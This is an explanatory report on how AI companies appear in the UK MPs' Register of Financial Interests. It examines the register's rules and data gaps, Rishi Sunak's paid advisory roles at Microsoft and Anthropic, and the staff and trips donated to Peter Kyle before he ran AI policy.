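# AI-company donations, paid roles and visits in the UK MPs' Register of Financial Interests

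## What MPs must declare, and how to find AI money in the register

The Register of Members' Financial Interests is the public record of what members of the UK House of Commons earn, own and receive from outside Parliament. MPs use it to declare second jobs, donations to their offices, free tickets, trips that someone else paid for and large shareholdings. The register dates from 1974, and the Commons tightened it in 1996 on the recommendation of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, according to the Institute for Government's *MPs' register of interests*. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards maintains the register and investigates MPs for breaking the rules.

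An interest belongs in the register if other people might reasonably think it influences an MP's actions, speeches or votes. *The Code of Conduct together with the Guide to the Rules* (2023), published by the House of Commons, adds that registering an interest doesn't imply wrongdoing. AI companies appear in the register as both employers and donors, but the register doesn't label them as AI companies, so finding them takes some knowledge of what MPs must register and what they may leave out.

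### Categories, thresholds and deadlines

The 2023 Guide is still in force. Nick Smith, the MP who answers for the House of Commons Commission, quoted it as the current rule in September 2026 (UK Parliament, *Members' Interests*, 2026). The Guide has ten categories, five of which cover most of what an AI company might give an MP.

| Category | Threshold | What the MP must write about the payer |
|---|---|---|
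| 1. Employment and earnings | Over £300 in total from one source in a calendar year | Name, address, and a brief description of the business "if not self evident" |
| 2. Donations and other support | Over £1,500, in one donation or in several of more than £500 each from one source in a calendar year | Name, address, legal status, company number |
| 3. Gifts, benefits and hospitality from UK sources | Over £300 in total from one source in a calendar year | Name, address, legal status, company number |
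| 4. Visits outside the UK | Over £300 in total from one source in a calendar year, unless the MP or UK public funds bear the whole cost | Name and address |
| 7. Shareholdings | More than 15% of a company, or a holding worth more than £70,000 | Name of the company and a brief description of its business |

The other five categories are gifts from abroad, land and property, miscellaneous interests, family members on the MP's payroll and family members who lobby.

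The threshold for registering gifts applies to their total value over the year. mySociety, a non-profit group that republishes parliamentary data, noticed that when the Labour MP Jim McMahon registered a pair of tickets worth £580 in 2025, he also had to add a £110 ticket from April. If the £110 ticket had been the only one, he would not have had to register it, and the public would not have known about it.

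Category 2 includes donations in kind, meaning goods, services or staff time, which the MP registers at their value in pounds. An employee whom a company lends to an MP's office at its own expense (a secondee) counts as one. MPs need not register placements under a few schemes approved by the parliamentary authorities, such as the Industry and Parliament Trust. Donors of more than £500 must also be "permissible", which for a company means being registered and doing business in the UK. A foreign AI company with no British subsidiary therefore cannot donate more than £500 to an MP's office, though it can still employ the MP or pay for a flight to California.

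An MP with an outside job must register the pay, the hours and the nature of the work. An MP who left ministerial office within the previous two years must also state whether they consulted the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), the watchdog that advised former ministers on new jobs. MPs may hold paid outside jobs but may not provide paid parliamentary advice. The Committee on Standards opened an inquiry into outside employment in January 2025. In November 2026, the campaign group Unlock Democracy was still asking when the committee would publish its findings (*Our letter on MPs' second jobs*).

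The threshold for registering shareholdings is generous. *The Loopholes That Allow MPs' Corrupt Conflicts of Interests to Go Undetected* (Byline Times, 2025) described a hypothetical MP who holds £69,000 of shares in a company, praises it in Parliament and never has to mention them. The written rules are stricter than this example suggests, because the House of Commons also requires MPs to register a smaller holding, as a miscellaneous interest, if other people might reasonably think it influences them. But the MP decides whether a holding meets that test, and outsiders have no easy way to check.

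MPs have 28 days to register a new interest or a change to an old one. New MPs have a month from their election to register their interests, including any benefits, other than earnings, received in the previous 12 months. The Commissioner's office publishes an updated register every fortnight while Parliament is sitting, so a gift registered on time can still take about six weeks to become public, and longer over a recess. An entry stays for 12 months after its registration, latest update or end date, whichever comes last, according to UK Parliament's *Register of Members' Financial Interests* (2026), so anyone looking for a donation from 2023 needs the old editions.

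In January 2026 the Commissioner, Daniel Greenberg, found that Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, had missed the deadline for registering interests seventeen times. *Rectification* (Greenberg, 2026) includes the complaint, which cited a payment of £43,491.60 from the broadcaster GB News that Farage received on 31 July and registered on 3 October. Greenberg accepted that the lateness was inadvertent and closed the case with an apology from Farage and notes on the entries.

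### Registering and declaring

An MP who has registered an interest in writing must also declare it whenever it is relevant, such as in a speech, on the form for a written question, at a select committee or in an email to a minister. The duty to declare is broader than the duty to register. It includes interests from the past year, money the MP has good reason to expect, a spouse's interests and anything relevant below the registration thresholds. MPs don't have to declare interests when they vote or ask a supplementary question in the chamber.

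A declaration has to be specific enough for a listener to understand the interest without looking it up, but many MPs just refer to "my entry in the register", a habit left over from an older version of the rules. mySociety's *WhoFundsThem* gives the example of Toby Perkins, who mentioned an interest when he spoke in a debate about Lawn Tennis Association projects but did not explain that the association had given him hospitality. Written questions reveal even less, because Parliament marks the published question to show that the MP has a relevant interest but does not publish which one.

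In 2026, a complaint by mySociety about questions from the MP Nick Timothy helped clarify how closely an interest must relate to a question before an MP has to declare it. The Commissioner upheld the part about four written questions on the taxation of racehorse training yards and racecourses, which Timothy had asked without declaring an honorary membership from the Jockey Club's Newmarket venue. He apologised to the House. The Commissioner declined to investigate another part, which linked questions about horseracing and gambling reform to a donation from the racehorse auctioneers Tattersalls. mySociety's *What we learned making a standards complaint* (2026) describes "too many hops" between donor and subject. Such indirect links are common in the AI industry. A planning decision on data centres can benefit a chip designer, a cloud company and a model developer at once, and it is hard to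 predict which of their gifts an MP would have to declare before asking about it.

A stricter rule applies to lobbying. For 12 months after receiving a reward from a company, an MP may not start or join proceedings that would bring that company a financial benefit. The House of Commons does not count a gain spread across a whole sector as such a benefit. An MP paid by an AI company could therefore argue for lighter regulation of AI in general, if they declared the job, but could not press for a contract for their employer.

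### What other records hold

Some dealings between AI companies and politicians are recorded outside the MPs' register. Ministers who sit in the Commons register their private interests like any other MP, but their departments publish the gifts and hospitality they receive as ministers, along with their meetings and travel. The Cabinet Office also keeps a list of ministers' interests, which does not give values. Members of the House of Lords have their own register, as do MPs' staff. The Electoral Commission records donations to political parties.

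The two systems overlap for donations to MPs themselves, but the threshold is £1,500 in the register and £2,230 in electoral law. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the House would align the thresholds, and Smith replied that this was for the Committee on Standards (Parallel Parliament, *Political Parties*, 2026).

All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs), informal groups of MPs and peers that outside organisations often fund, also register their own benefits. An MP who benefits personally must make a separate entry and name the original donor, if the donor can be identified.

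### Why there is no total for AI money

The register has no industry code. Parliament publishes each entry as a numbered record through its interests API, which lets other programs fetch the data. The record of a gift from Google UK to the Labour MP Dan Aldridge in June 2025 has fields for the donor's name, address, legal status and number at Companies House, the official register of companies, but no field for what the donor does (UK Parliament, 2025). This is because, under the rules in the table above, MPs describe the business of an employer or a company they own shares in, but never that of a donor.

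Even the descriptions of employers are patchy. In UK Parliament data, Rishi Sunak's entry for his role at Anthropic gives the payer's business as "Artificial intelligence company". His other AI employer is Microsoft, whose business an MP could reasonably consider too obvious to describe. A search for "artificial intelligence" therefore finds his Anthropic role but can miss his Microsoft one.

Searching for "AI" in company names can also overcount AI money. If a payment processor with "AI" in its name hired an MP, a keyword search would count the MP's whole salary as AI money.

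Adding industry codes from other sources is of limited help. Consolidate, a website that joins the register to other public data, shows each company's activity as listed at Companies House. In June 2026 an MP registered two passes to London Tech Week, worth £3,333, from an events company. Consolidate's page for the donor, *INFORMA TELECOMS & MEDIA LIMITED*, lists it under "management consultancy activities".

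The categories are not a reliable guide either. The data lists Aldridge's benefit from Google UK under category 2, as support for his work as an MP, while UK Parliament (2025) lists one that Fred Thomas, another Labour MP, received from the same company under category 3, as a gift. A total for either category alone would omit one of them. Pay can also be hard to trace, because a salary can be in a different record from the job. In the data from UK Parliament (2026), the summary of Sunak's pay record contains just a start date and a sum, and only a reference number links it to Anthropic.

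Better data would fix most of these problems, but it would not settle what counts as AI money. Aldridge, for example, attended a music festival as a guest of YouTube, which is owned by Google, a leading AI developer. The festival counts if gifts are classified by donor but not if they are classified by occasion, and either choice is defensible. For most purposes, the safer method is to start with a list of companies, search for each by name and company number, and publish the list with the results.

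### The tools, and what volunteers found

Several groups have built tools to make such searches easier. mySociety runs TheyWorkForYou, which reprints each MP's entry, offers the whole register as spreadsheets and marks what has changed since the previous edition. Readers can use the marked changes to get around the 12-month rule, by following an MP's entry back through editions that Parliament has since replaced. Until 2024, mySociety had to extract the data from web pages, which made it hard to compare MPs, according to its *Improving the register of MPs' interests* (2024). Parliament has since changed how it collects the information, and mySociety called the result a big improvement. Consolidate's *Interests* uses the same official data.

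Clare Spencer of the BBC and Juan Ginzo of The Times built the MP Interests Tracker, which grew out of a 2023 fellowship. It used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to turn the free text of each entry into structured data, so that reporters could link MPs to particular companies and industries even where MPs had written a company's name in different ways. According to *How AI can help journalists track MPs financial interests*, Ginzo found the tracker good for story ideas but not fully reliable, since it could miss important entries. It is therefore a poor basis for calculating a total.

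The most thorough check has been a human one. For mySociety's *WhoFundsThem* (2025), 50 volunteers went through the register line by line for all 650 MPs. They worked from a set of 32 questions per MP and compared the entries with Companies House records, MPs' websites and debates. Byline Times reported the main numbers, which cover September 2023 to September 2024:

- The volunteers found 37 interests that MPs should have registered and had not. Some of the MPs acknowledged the oversight.
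- MPs who had reported no donations in August 2024, in the first register after the general election, reported more than £150,000 of them in September. With candidates for the Conservative leadership included, the figure passed £275,000.
- Forty MPs had interests linked to gambling, to oil and gas, or to governments that the research group Freedom House rates "not free".

The volunteers also tried to research what each named company does, which anyone counting AI donors would need to do. mySociety told the Committee on Standards that they "ran into massive obstacles", including contradictory entries and others that MPs had not kept up to date. The 37 omissions are best read as a minimum, since a check against Companies House can reveal undeclared directorships but not undeclared hospitality such as dinners.

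The figure of forty MPs is the closest to an industry count across the whole House, but technology was not among the industries mySociety flagged. Other analysts have grouped the register's entries differently. In the year after the 2024 election, 236 MPs had gifts worth £477,539 from UK sources and 144 had overseas trips worth £810,761, according to PA news agency analysis reported by LBC. LabourList's *Labour MPs receive more in hospitality from Middle East than unions* (2026) grouped Labour MPs' 2025 entries by type of donor and found £142,621 from four Middle Eastern countries, compared with £141,340 from trade unions.

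The closest published figure for AI specifically comes from other data. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) counted AI-related lobbying of UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament, and found an eleven-fold rise in three years from a base of 42 in 2022. These are contacts with politicians, most of them in government, and have no monetary value attached. The count would not include a backbench MP's salary from an AI company or a festival ticket.

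## Rishi Sunak's paid roles at Microsoft and Anthropic

Rishi Sunak was prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024 and remains the Conservative MP for Richmond and Northallerton. In office he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. In autumn 2025 he became a paid senior adviser to Microsoft and to Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models. He has since registered £1,114,735 in pay from the two companies for an estimated 166 hours of work.

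### The entries

Sunak registered both jobs on 29 October 2025. The entries from UK Parliament (2025) give 9 October as the start date and record that he had consulted ACOBA. He registered the pay later and separately. The figures below come from UK Parliament (2026) for Anthropic and UK Parliament (2026) for Microsoft, except the hourly rates, which are the value divided by the hours.

| | Anthropic | Microsoft |
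|---|---|---|
| Date Sunak registered the pay | 9 January 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Period of the agreement | 26 September 2025 to 26 September 2026 | 9 October 2025 to 9 October 2026 |
| Form of pay | 3,547 shares | Money |
| Registered value | £373,000 | £741,735 |
| Estimated hours | 70 | 96 |
| Value per hour | About £5,300 | About £7,700 |

The hourly rates depend on the accuracy of Sunak's estimates of his hours. They are well below what he earns for speeches. TheyWorkForYou's *Registers of Interests* (2026) lists £188,476 for four hours' work for the South Korean company Chosun Media, or about £47,000 an hour. His Sunday Times column pays £28,500 a quarter for five hours a week, or about £440 an hour.

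The Anthropic job starts on 9 October in the entry for the role, but on 26 September in the entry for the pay. Sunak registered the role 33 days after the earlier date. He could still have met the 28-day deadline, because an MP has to register earnings only after receiving more than £300 from the same source, however long ago the job began.

The same rule explains why the Microsoft sum appeared in the register about nine months after the job did. An MP who is paid regularly under a contract of a year or more may register the pay in advance or register each payment within 28 days of receiving it. Until August 2026, Sunak's Microsoft entry had only a note that any payments would appear below it.

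Sunak converted the Microsoft money from dollars at the exchange rate of 31 July 2026, five days before he registered it. If the money arrived on or around that date, he registered it well within the deadline. He similarly registered his job at the investment bank Goldman Sachs in July 2025 and his first pay from it in February 2026. There is no sign of a late entry, but for most of the Microsoft contract the public did not know how much the company was paying the former prime minister.

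### What the shares were worth

Sunak valued the 3,547 shares at £373,000, or about £105 each, based on a private valuation of Anthropic at the start of his contract. He was to receive them in stages over the year, but the entry doesn't give the vesting schedule. The later shares would have been worth more or less than £105 each when he received them if the price had changed by then.

MPs who register pay in advance must register any later variation to the information they gave. The Guide doesn't specify whether a change in a share's price counts as a variation. In June 2026 the entry still had the opening value.

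Scaling £373,000 in line with a newer valuation of Anthropic would probably give the wrong figure, because companies that raise money usually issue new shares, which dilutes the existing ones. If Anthropic's total value doubled while its number of shares grew by 10%, each share would be worth about 82% more, and Sunak's would be worth about £678,000, not £746,000. A share split could cause a much bigger error for anyone who multiplied the new share price by his original 3,547 shares. If Anthropic divided every share into ten, Sunak would have 35,470 shares at a tenth of the price, and that calculation would give only a tenth of their value.

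A sound comparison would need a later price for the same class of share, adjusted for any split, but Sunak's entry doesn't give the class. The £373,000 is therefore best read as the value of the offer when he took the job. It may differ greatly from what he, or the charity he gave it to, eventually received.

Shares worth more than £70,000 must also be registered as a shareholding. At £105 each, a holding passes that threshold at 666 shares, less than a fifth of the total. In June 2026, the only shareholding in Sunak's entry was in the company that supports his and his wife's public activities. The Anthropic shares may be absent because he gave them away as he received them, or because most of them had yet to vest.

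### The unnamed charity

Sunak marked both payments as donated to a charity, but neither entry names it, apparently because the form has a field for the recipient's name only when the recipient type is "Other", and Sunak's was "Charity". The form also has a single answer for donations already made and those still to come, so the entries don't show whether the charity has received the money yet.

Sunak told ACOBA that his pay from both companies would go to The Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife, Akshata Murty, set up to improve numeracy, and that he would not benefit financially from the Microsoft job. His register entry in June 2026 didn't mention The Richmond Project.

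### ACOBA's advice

ACOBA published its advice on both jobs on 9 October 2025. It considered whether each job could look like a reward for something Sunak had done in office, whether he had inside information that would help the company, and whether hiring him could give it access to the government.

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic cleared Sunak of the concern that the role was a reward for his decisions in office. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic specifically, and the company's agreements with the government, including a February 2025 memorandum on using AI in public services, came after he had left office. Sunak said he had never met Anthropic one to one, but he did meet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a roundtable on 24 May 2023.

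ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft lists Sunak's contacts across the technology industry, including a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on 24 April 2023. This could be a separate meeting, or the May roundtable listed under the wrong month.

Microsoft had much more at stake in its relations with the government. It is a major supplier, and ACOBA put public spending on its products under an October 2024 agreement at £1.4 billion a year in one passage and about £9 billion over five years (£1.8 billion a year) in another. As prime minister, Sunak had announced a £2.5 billion Microsoft investment in British AI infrastructure. He had also met one to one with OpenAI, whose largest investor was Microsoft.

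However, Sunak's government also passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which gave the competition regulator new powers over large technology companies and could hurt Microsoft's cloud business. The Cabinet Office thought it unlikely that he had been directly involved in departments' decisions on Microsoft contracts. ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably think he had acted in expectation of the job.

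The committee was less relaxed about access. Sunak had been out of office for 14 months, which made his inside information less useful, but both companies had a strong interest in government policy while ministers were still debating how to regulate AI. ACOBA saw a "reasonable concern" that his appointments could appear to offer unfair access and influence. It set the same conditions for each job:

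- Sunak must not use privileged information from his time as a minister.
- He must not lobby the government for the company or use his government contacts to its advantage.
- He must not advise the company on bids or contracts relating to the government's work.
- He must limit his advice to strategy, macroeconomics and geopolitics, and avoid matters that conflict with his time as prime minister.
- He must not initiate any contact with the government on the company's behalf.

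ACOBA's ban on using privileged information has no end date. Its other restrictions, including the one on lobbying, ran for two years from Sunak's last day as a minister in July 2024. They therefore ended in July 2026, with more than two months left on each one-year contract.

ACOBA didn't last that long. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had decided in July 2025 to abolish it and promised a tougher system. Barber's *Rishi Sunak takes on paid adviser roles at Microsoft and AI firm*, published by the left-wing news site Left Foot Forward, reported that ACOBA's work was to pass to the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards and the Civil Service Commission. Critics had long called ACOBA "toothless". Its letters to Sunak support that criticism, because they describe compliance as his personal responsibility and set no penalty for breaking the conditions.

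### Whether the jobs continued

*Rishi Sunak banned from Company's AI despite Adviser Role* (Manga, 2026) reports that Sunak was still an Anthropic adviser in June 2026 and was among the people unable to use the company's most advanced models. It is unclear whether he renewed either contract when it ended that autumn. He did continue other paid work. OpenRealm's *Rishi Sunak*, a page that republishes his register entries, lists two speaking fees totalling £304,568, received on 2 October.

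Entries stay in the register for a year after a job ends, so an entry for the Anthropic job in December 2026 would not prove that Sunak still had it. If he renewed with Microsoft and again waited for payment before registering the sum, the new figure might not appear until summer 2027. Because he would have left office more than two years earlier, he would also no longer have to state whether he had taken advice on a new job.

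### The criticism and the replies

Barber complained that Sunak had "cashed in" on a series of lucrative jobs after promising to spend more time in his constituency. She put his earnings from second jobs since the 2024 election at over £587,000, second only to Nigel Farage among MPs. That total consisted of three speaking fees and more than £81,000 in expenses from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. None of it came from Microsoft or Anthropic, whose payments have since added almost twice that amount.

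The campaign group 38 Degrees opposes MPs' second jobs in general. Visitors to its website, *They Work for Who?*, can enter a postcode to see what their MP has registered and sign a petition for a ban. The site ranks MPs by total declared value, which it describes as the extra they have "taken home" on top of a salary of £98,599. Sunak's registered pay from the two AI roles is more than eleven times that salary, but he says he is giving the money away, so "taken home" describes it poorly.

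In a LinkedIn post reported by SiliconANGLE (2025), Sunak said he would advise Microsoft on macroeconomic and geopolitical trends and speak at its annual summit, but would not advise on UK policy. He said he was delighted to work with two of the world's leading technology firms, according to Business Today's *Rishi Sunak joins Microsoft and Anthropic as paid adviser* (2025).

In a statement quoted in AFP's *UK ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic said Sunak's experience would provide "valuable strategic perspective" and promised that he would follow Parliament's rules on conflicts of interest. Anthropic had already told ACOBA that other senior staff would handle its dealings with the government. Microsoft told ACOBA that his role would involve no lobbying and that it had a robust system for dealing with conflicts.

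Sunak's donations of his pay to charity are a good answer to the charge that he was enriching himself. They do little about the access problem that worried ACOBA, because a company gets the same adviser whether or not he keeps the money. On access, the public mostly has to rely on written assurances from Sunak and his employers.

### What an MP with a second job may do

ACOBA's lobbying ban has expired, but Parliament's 12-month ban on paid lobbying still applies to Sunak. If the Microsoft money arrived at the end of July 2026, he may not use parliamentary proceedings, or approaches to ministers and officials, to seek a financial benefit for Microsoft until the end of July 2027. If Anthropic shares vested on the last day of his contract, the ban for that company would last until late September 2027. Under the Guide, an MP can end the ban early by repaying the company in full, but there is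 no similar provision for giving the money to charity.

Parliament's ban is narrower than ACOBA's. It lets Sunak press for changes that would benefit the whole AI industry, whereas ACOBA told him not to initiate contact with the government for his employers on any subject.

The ban on paid parliamentary advice covers work as a parliamentary strategist or consultant. An MP may still be a paid "senior advisor" on other subjects. Sunak describes his work as a kind of internal think tank on economics and geopolitics, which would fall outside the ban. MPs also may not sign a contract that limits their independence in Parliament.

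Within these limits, Sunak may speak about AI in the Commons as long as he declares the jobs. Parliament's duty to declare doesn't extend to journalism, so he wouldn't have to tell Sunday Times readers about the jobs if he argued for lighter AI regulation in his column there. The column began on 21 October 2025, less than two weeks after the AI jobs became public, and his contract runs until October 2027.

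The government has been stricter with people who run public bodies. Matt Clifford was chair of ARIA, the state agency that funds high-risk research, when he agreed to join Anthropic in 2026. Officials first required him to stay out of decisions that might benefit the company. He resigned in September, four days after the job became public. The science minister, Chris McDonald, agreed that Clifford could stay on for a short transition, and the interim permanent secretary, the top civil servant in McDonald's department, approved safeguards that ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic in that time (McDonald, 2026). A backbench MP has far less direct power over public money, which partly justifies the difference. The closest equivalent in Parliament is the rule that select committee members should stand aside from work on a report if their personal interests may reflect on it.

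Reform of the rules on outside employment has stalled while the Committee on Standards completes its inquiry. A limit on hours would barely affect Sunak's AI work, which took about three hours a week. A limit on earnings would restrict it much more, unless the rule exempted pay that MPs give to charity.

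## Staff and trips donated to Peter Kyle before he ran AI policy

Peter Kyle was Labour's shadow technology secretary until the party won the July 2024 general election. He then ran DSIT, the ministry responsible for AI policy, until September 2025. Technology companies provided him with staff and travel, not pay, before he entered government, whereas Sunak took paid jobs with AI companies after leaving it.

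### The entries

Parallel Parliament's *Peter Kyle Financial Disclosures* has the full text of his entries. Six donations relate to his technology brief:

| Donor | What Kyle received | Dates | Registered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute | Trip to Brussels for a short programme on science and technology policy | 23–25 October 2023 | £1,694 |
| Public Digital | Secondee, four days a week | 8 January–8 April 2024 | £33,280 |
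| Lord Sainsbury | Flights, travel and accommodation in the United States | 2–14 February 2024 | £10,906.62 |
| Hakluyt | Driver in San Francisco on the same trip | 2–14 February 2024 | £2,758.95 |
| Public Digital | Secondee, four days a week | 9 April–9 July 2024 | £33,280 |
| Faculty AI | Secondee, one day a week | 1 May–28 June 2024 | £36,000 |

Together they were worth about £118,000, of which £102,560 was staff time. Kyle registered each secondment within 28 days of its start and each trip within 28 days of his return. The entries are no longer in the register. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Changes to the Register of Members' Interests*, the Faculty entry dropped out in July 2025 and the last Public Digital entry in August.

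Only Faculty, which builds AI software and advises clients on AI, is clearly an AI company, and only its entry mentions AI. Public Digital is a technology consultancy, and its secondee worked on Kyle's science and technology brief as a whole. Kyle's largest donor was Simon Ruddick, a private individual who gave him £125,000 in five donations between 2019 and 2023.

Kyle's entry for the American trip mentions unnamed "tech and digital firms on the West Coast". openDemocracy's *Jet-setters, partygoers and double-jobbers* (2024) reported that they included Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple. Sainsbury is a Labour peer and one of the party's biggest donors. Hakluyt is a consultancy founded by former MI6 officers. Little is known about its clients, so the public can't tell whether its driver was taking Kyle to meet any of those clients.

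### Faculty's £36,000

If the Faculty secondee worked one day in each of the nine weeks, each day was worth £4,000. The same calculation for Public Digital gives £640 a day. Those nine days from Faculty were worth more than half the £68,000 value of a staff member whom Labour Together, a think tank close to Keir Starmer, lent to the Labour MP Shabana Mahmood for a year.

Kyle's entry doesn't explain the figure. openDemocracy (2026) put the rate at about £600 an hour. Faculty did not respond to its request for comment.

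Kyle may have registered what Faculty would have charged a client. Consultancies charge clients much more than they pay their staff, so openDemocracy may have been wrong to assume that the figure reflected the secondee's salary. The secondee may also have worked more than one day a week. Nine weeks at four days a week and £1,000 a day would come to exactly £36,000. Or Kyle may have made a mistake.

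He registered the donation on 1 May 2024, the day the secondment began, so the £36,000 was an estimate of work not yet done. He didn't revise it after Sunak called the election three weeks later. Consolidate's *FACULTY SCIENCE LIMITED* lists a non-cash donation to Labour of the same value, dated 28 June 2024. The matching value makes a typing error less likely but doesn't explain the rate.

The registered values are a poor guide to how much help each company gave. Public Digital provided about 104 days of work and Faculty about nine, but Faculty made the largest single donation of the six. At Public Digital's daily rate, Faculty's nine days would have been worth £5,760.

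### Why an opposition party borrows staff

Kyle had good reasons to want the help. A shadow minister prepares policy with a small office and no civil servants, and few MPs' offices employ anyone who can assess an AI company's technical claims. Labour was also well ahead in the polls, so mistakes in its AI policy could soon have become government policy.

The Institute for Government lists secondments among the ways departments can get expert scrutiny of their work and teach officials new methods. The case for secondments is stronger for an opposition party, which starts with less expertise. Kyle did seek advice elsewhere. The University of Cambridge described a day of meetings he had with academics and industry experts on AI policy, but that is no substitute for someone who can research and draft policy every week.

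Such donations are a problem because the donor has its own interests. Faculty already had a contract with DSIT when it lent an employee to Kyle, who was likely to run the department. A charity or small publisher with different views on AI would find it much harder to donate £36,000 of staff time. More public funding for opposition researchers would reduce the need for such donations, at some cost to taxpayers.

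### Emily Middleton's job at DSIT

Public Digital's secondee was Emily Middleton, one of its partners. Within weeks of the election, DSIT made her a director general, one of the most senior ranks in the civil service, with a salary between £125,000 and £208,100. The BBC's *Labour under fire over second top civil service job* reported a letter in which Andrew Griffith, the Conservative shadow science secretary, called it a "new and clear precedent" for a minister to appoint someone whose employer had recently made a large political donation. The government said it had followed civil service recruitment rules.

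DSIT hired Middleton without an open competition. Kanishka Narayan, a DSIT minister, later justified this in an answer, saying the department had an immediate need for specialist skills to design a new digital centre of government (Parallel Parliament, *Emily Middleton*, 2025). The Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments, told the BBC that it had granted more than 100 such exceptions in the previous 12 months.

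Kyle's own part in the appointment is less clear. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request lists a paper that officials sent him on 11 July, a week after the election, asking for his preferred approach to senior appointments. Government policy requires the secretary of state to review any exception to the rule of advertising senior posts externally. Kyle therefore had a formal role in filling such posts, but this doesn't establish that he chose Middleton.

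DSIT shared her CV with the Public Appointments Commissioner on the same day. The CV extract in DSIT's *Internal review* (2024) describes her as an adviser on secondment to the Labour Party, leading its policy work on digital public services. It doesn't mention Kyle or the value of the donation. DSIT gives 4 July as the end of the secondment, five days before the date in the register.

In September 2024 a peer asked whether Kyle had told DSIT's permanent secretary about the donated staff before the appointment, and whether anyone had considered recusing him from the decision. The reply, on Parallel Parliament's *Emily Middleton* (2024), was that Kyle had registered the secondment and DSIT had managed conflicts of interest "in line with usual practice". It didn't address recusal. A year later, the DSIT minister Feryal Clark confirmed that the Civil Service Commission had seen the secondment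 on Middleton's CV, according to Parallel Parliament. But the commission had told the BBC that it doesn't take donations into account and leaves propriety checks to the department.

An innocent explanation for the appointment is that Middleton had spent six months leading the policy that the new job would put into practice. But an open competition would have tested whether she was the best candidate. She remains a senior official, and her current brief includes the use of AI across the public sector, according to her government biography, *Emily Middleton*.

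### Faculty's contracts and the question about recusal

In March 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle had recused himself from decisions relating to Faculty. Clark's answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Faculty* (2025), covered one DSIT contract, worth £2,344,378. She said officials had run the procurement without ministers' involvement and the contract had begun in February 2024, five months before Kyle took office.

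The dates support her. According to Contracts Finder (2024), the government's database of public contracts, bidding closed in October 2023, and DSIT awarded Faculty the contract to develop and run the Counter-Disinformation Platform on 20 February 2024. Kyle was in opposition at the time, and Faculty's secondee did not start in his office until May, so the donation can't explain the award.

DSIT didn't publish the contract until 7 November 2024, which may have caused confusion. An MP, possibly the same one, asked on the same day about a Faculty contract awarded "in November 2024" and whether Kyle had discussed it with the education secretary. Clark gave an identical answer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Faculty* (2025).

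Her answers left out another contract, which DSIT awarded to Faculty on 16 October 2024, when Kyle was running the department. Contracts Finder (2024) gives its value as £298,630. Faculty was to help the AI Safety Institute map how attackers could get around the safeguards on advanced AI models. Clark's point about the timing doesn't apply to this contract, though there is no evidence that Kyle had any part in awarding it. She also didn't say in her answer whether Kyle would stay out of future decisions about Faculty.

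Faculty has won larger contracts from other departments since the election. openDemocracy reported that they included the company's two biggest ever, worth £6 million from the Department for Education and £4.5 million from the housing ministry. This growth under Labour is weak evidence that the secondment helped, because Faculty was a successful government supplier long before it lent anyone to Kyle. Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for ‘content store’* put its public sector contracts at about £45 million over three years, most of them under the Conservatives.

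Faculty also lent DSIT a mid-level employee for four months from October 2024, according to openDemocracy, which could not establish whether this was the person who had worked for Kyle. The government declined to answer openDemocracy's questions about the work.

### Kyle's dealings with technology companies in office

Few of the companies that Kyle dealt with most as a minister were his donors. *Revealed*, an investigation by Democracy for Sale, a newsletter on money and influence in politics, counted 161 meetings between ministers or senior officials and five large American technology companies or two industry lobby groups in Labour's first six months in government. Google, which had taken Kyle to the BRIT Awards in 2022, had more meetings than any other technology company.

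Documents the newsletter obtained under freedom of information law describe two of Kyle's meetings. On 24 July 2024 he met Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, for 25 minutes. Hassabis agreed to act as an industry "sense check" on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety.

In September, Kyle and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, held a call with executives from Amazon's cloud business. The Competition and Markets Authority was then investigating Amazon's position in cloud computing and its investment in Anthropic. Kyle told the executives that the regulator was independent, but also called himself the "sector's champion" and said he "would advocate" for Amazon. Later that month the regulator dropped its inquiry into the Anthropic investment.

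The timing looks bad, and the documents show that Kyle, as a minister, offered to speak up for a company under investigation. It is fair to criticise that offer whatever happened next. But the documents don't show that he contacted the regulator about the case or affected its decision, and the cloud investigation continued. DSIT told Democracy for Sale that it made "no apologies for regularly engaging with the sector" and would always act in the public interest.

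On the same call, Kyle reminded Amazon of their contact while he was in opposition, including his visit to Seattle, where the company has its headquarters. He probably meant the February trip, the only American visit in his 2024 entries. Sainsbury and Hakluyt paid for it, so Amazon does not appear in the entry, but the trip still gave the company a relationship with a future minister.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear in Kyle's register entries either, but both met him when he was technology secretary. DSIT (2025) lists two meetings between Kyle and OpenAI in the first three months of 2025 and four with Anthropic, including one to sign a memorandum of understanding. He also met creative businesses about AI and copyright, and online safety campaigners. Faculty is not named in any of his meetings.

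### Matt Clifford's interests

Matt Clifford, the investor who later resigned as chair of ARIA after agreeing to join Anthropic, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the Labour government in the summer of 2024. In January 2025 Starmer accepted all 50 of its recommendations and appointed him an adviser. Clifford is not an MP, so DSIT publishes his declaration of interests.

That declaration, DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), lists shares in Faculty, marked "now divested in full" by February 2025. The terms of his appointment as adviser required him to sell the shares as soon as reasonably possible, for no more than they were worth when he signed, and to stay out of procurement decisions. These precautions were sensible, but they date from January 2025, so he apparently still owned part of Faculty while writing the plan.

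The declaration omits Clifford's role at Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million investment fund focused on AI and an offshoot of the firm that paid for Kyle's driver. Clifford joined the fund's advisory board in June 2024, the month before he began work on the plan. When Democracy for Sale asked about the omission for its article *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment*, DSIT said he had left, although the fund's website still listed him. The fund then said he had stepped down that week.

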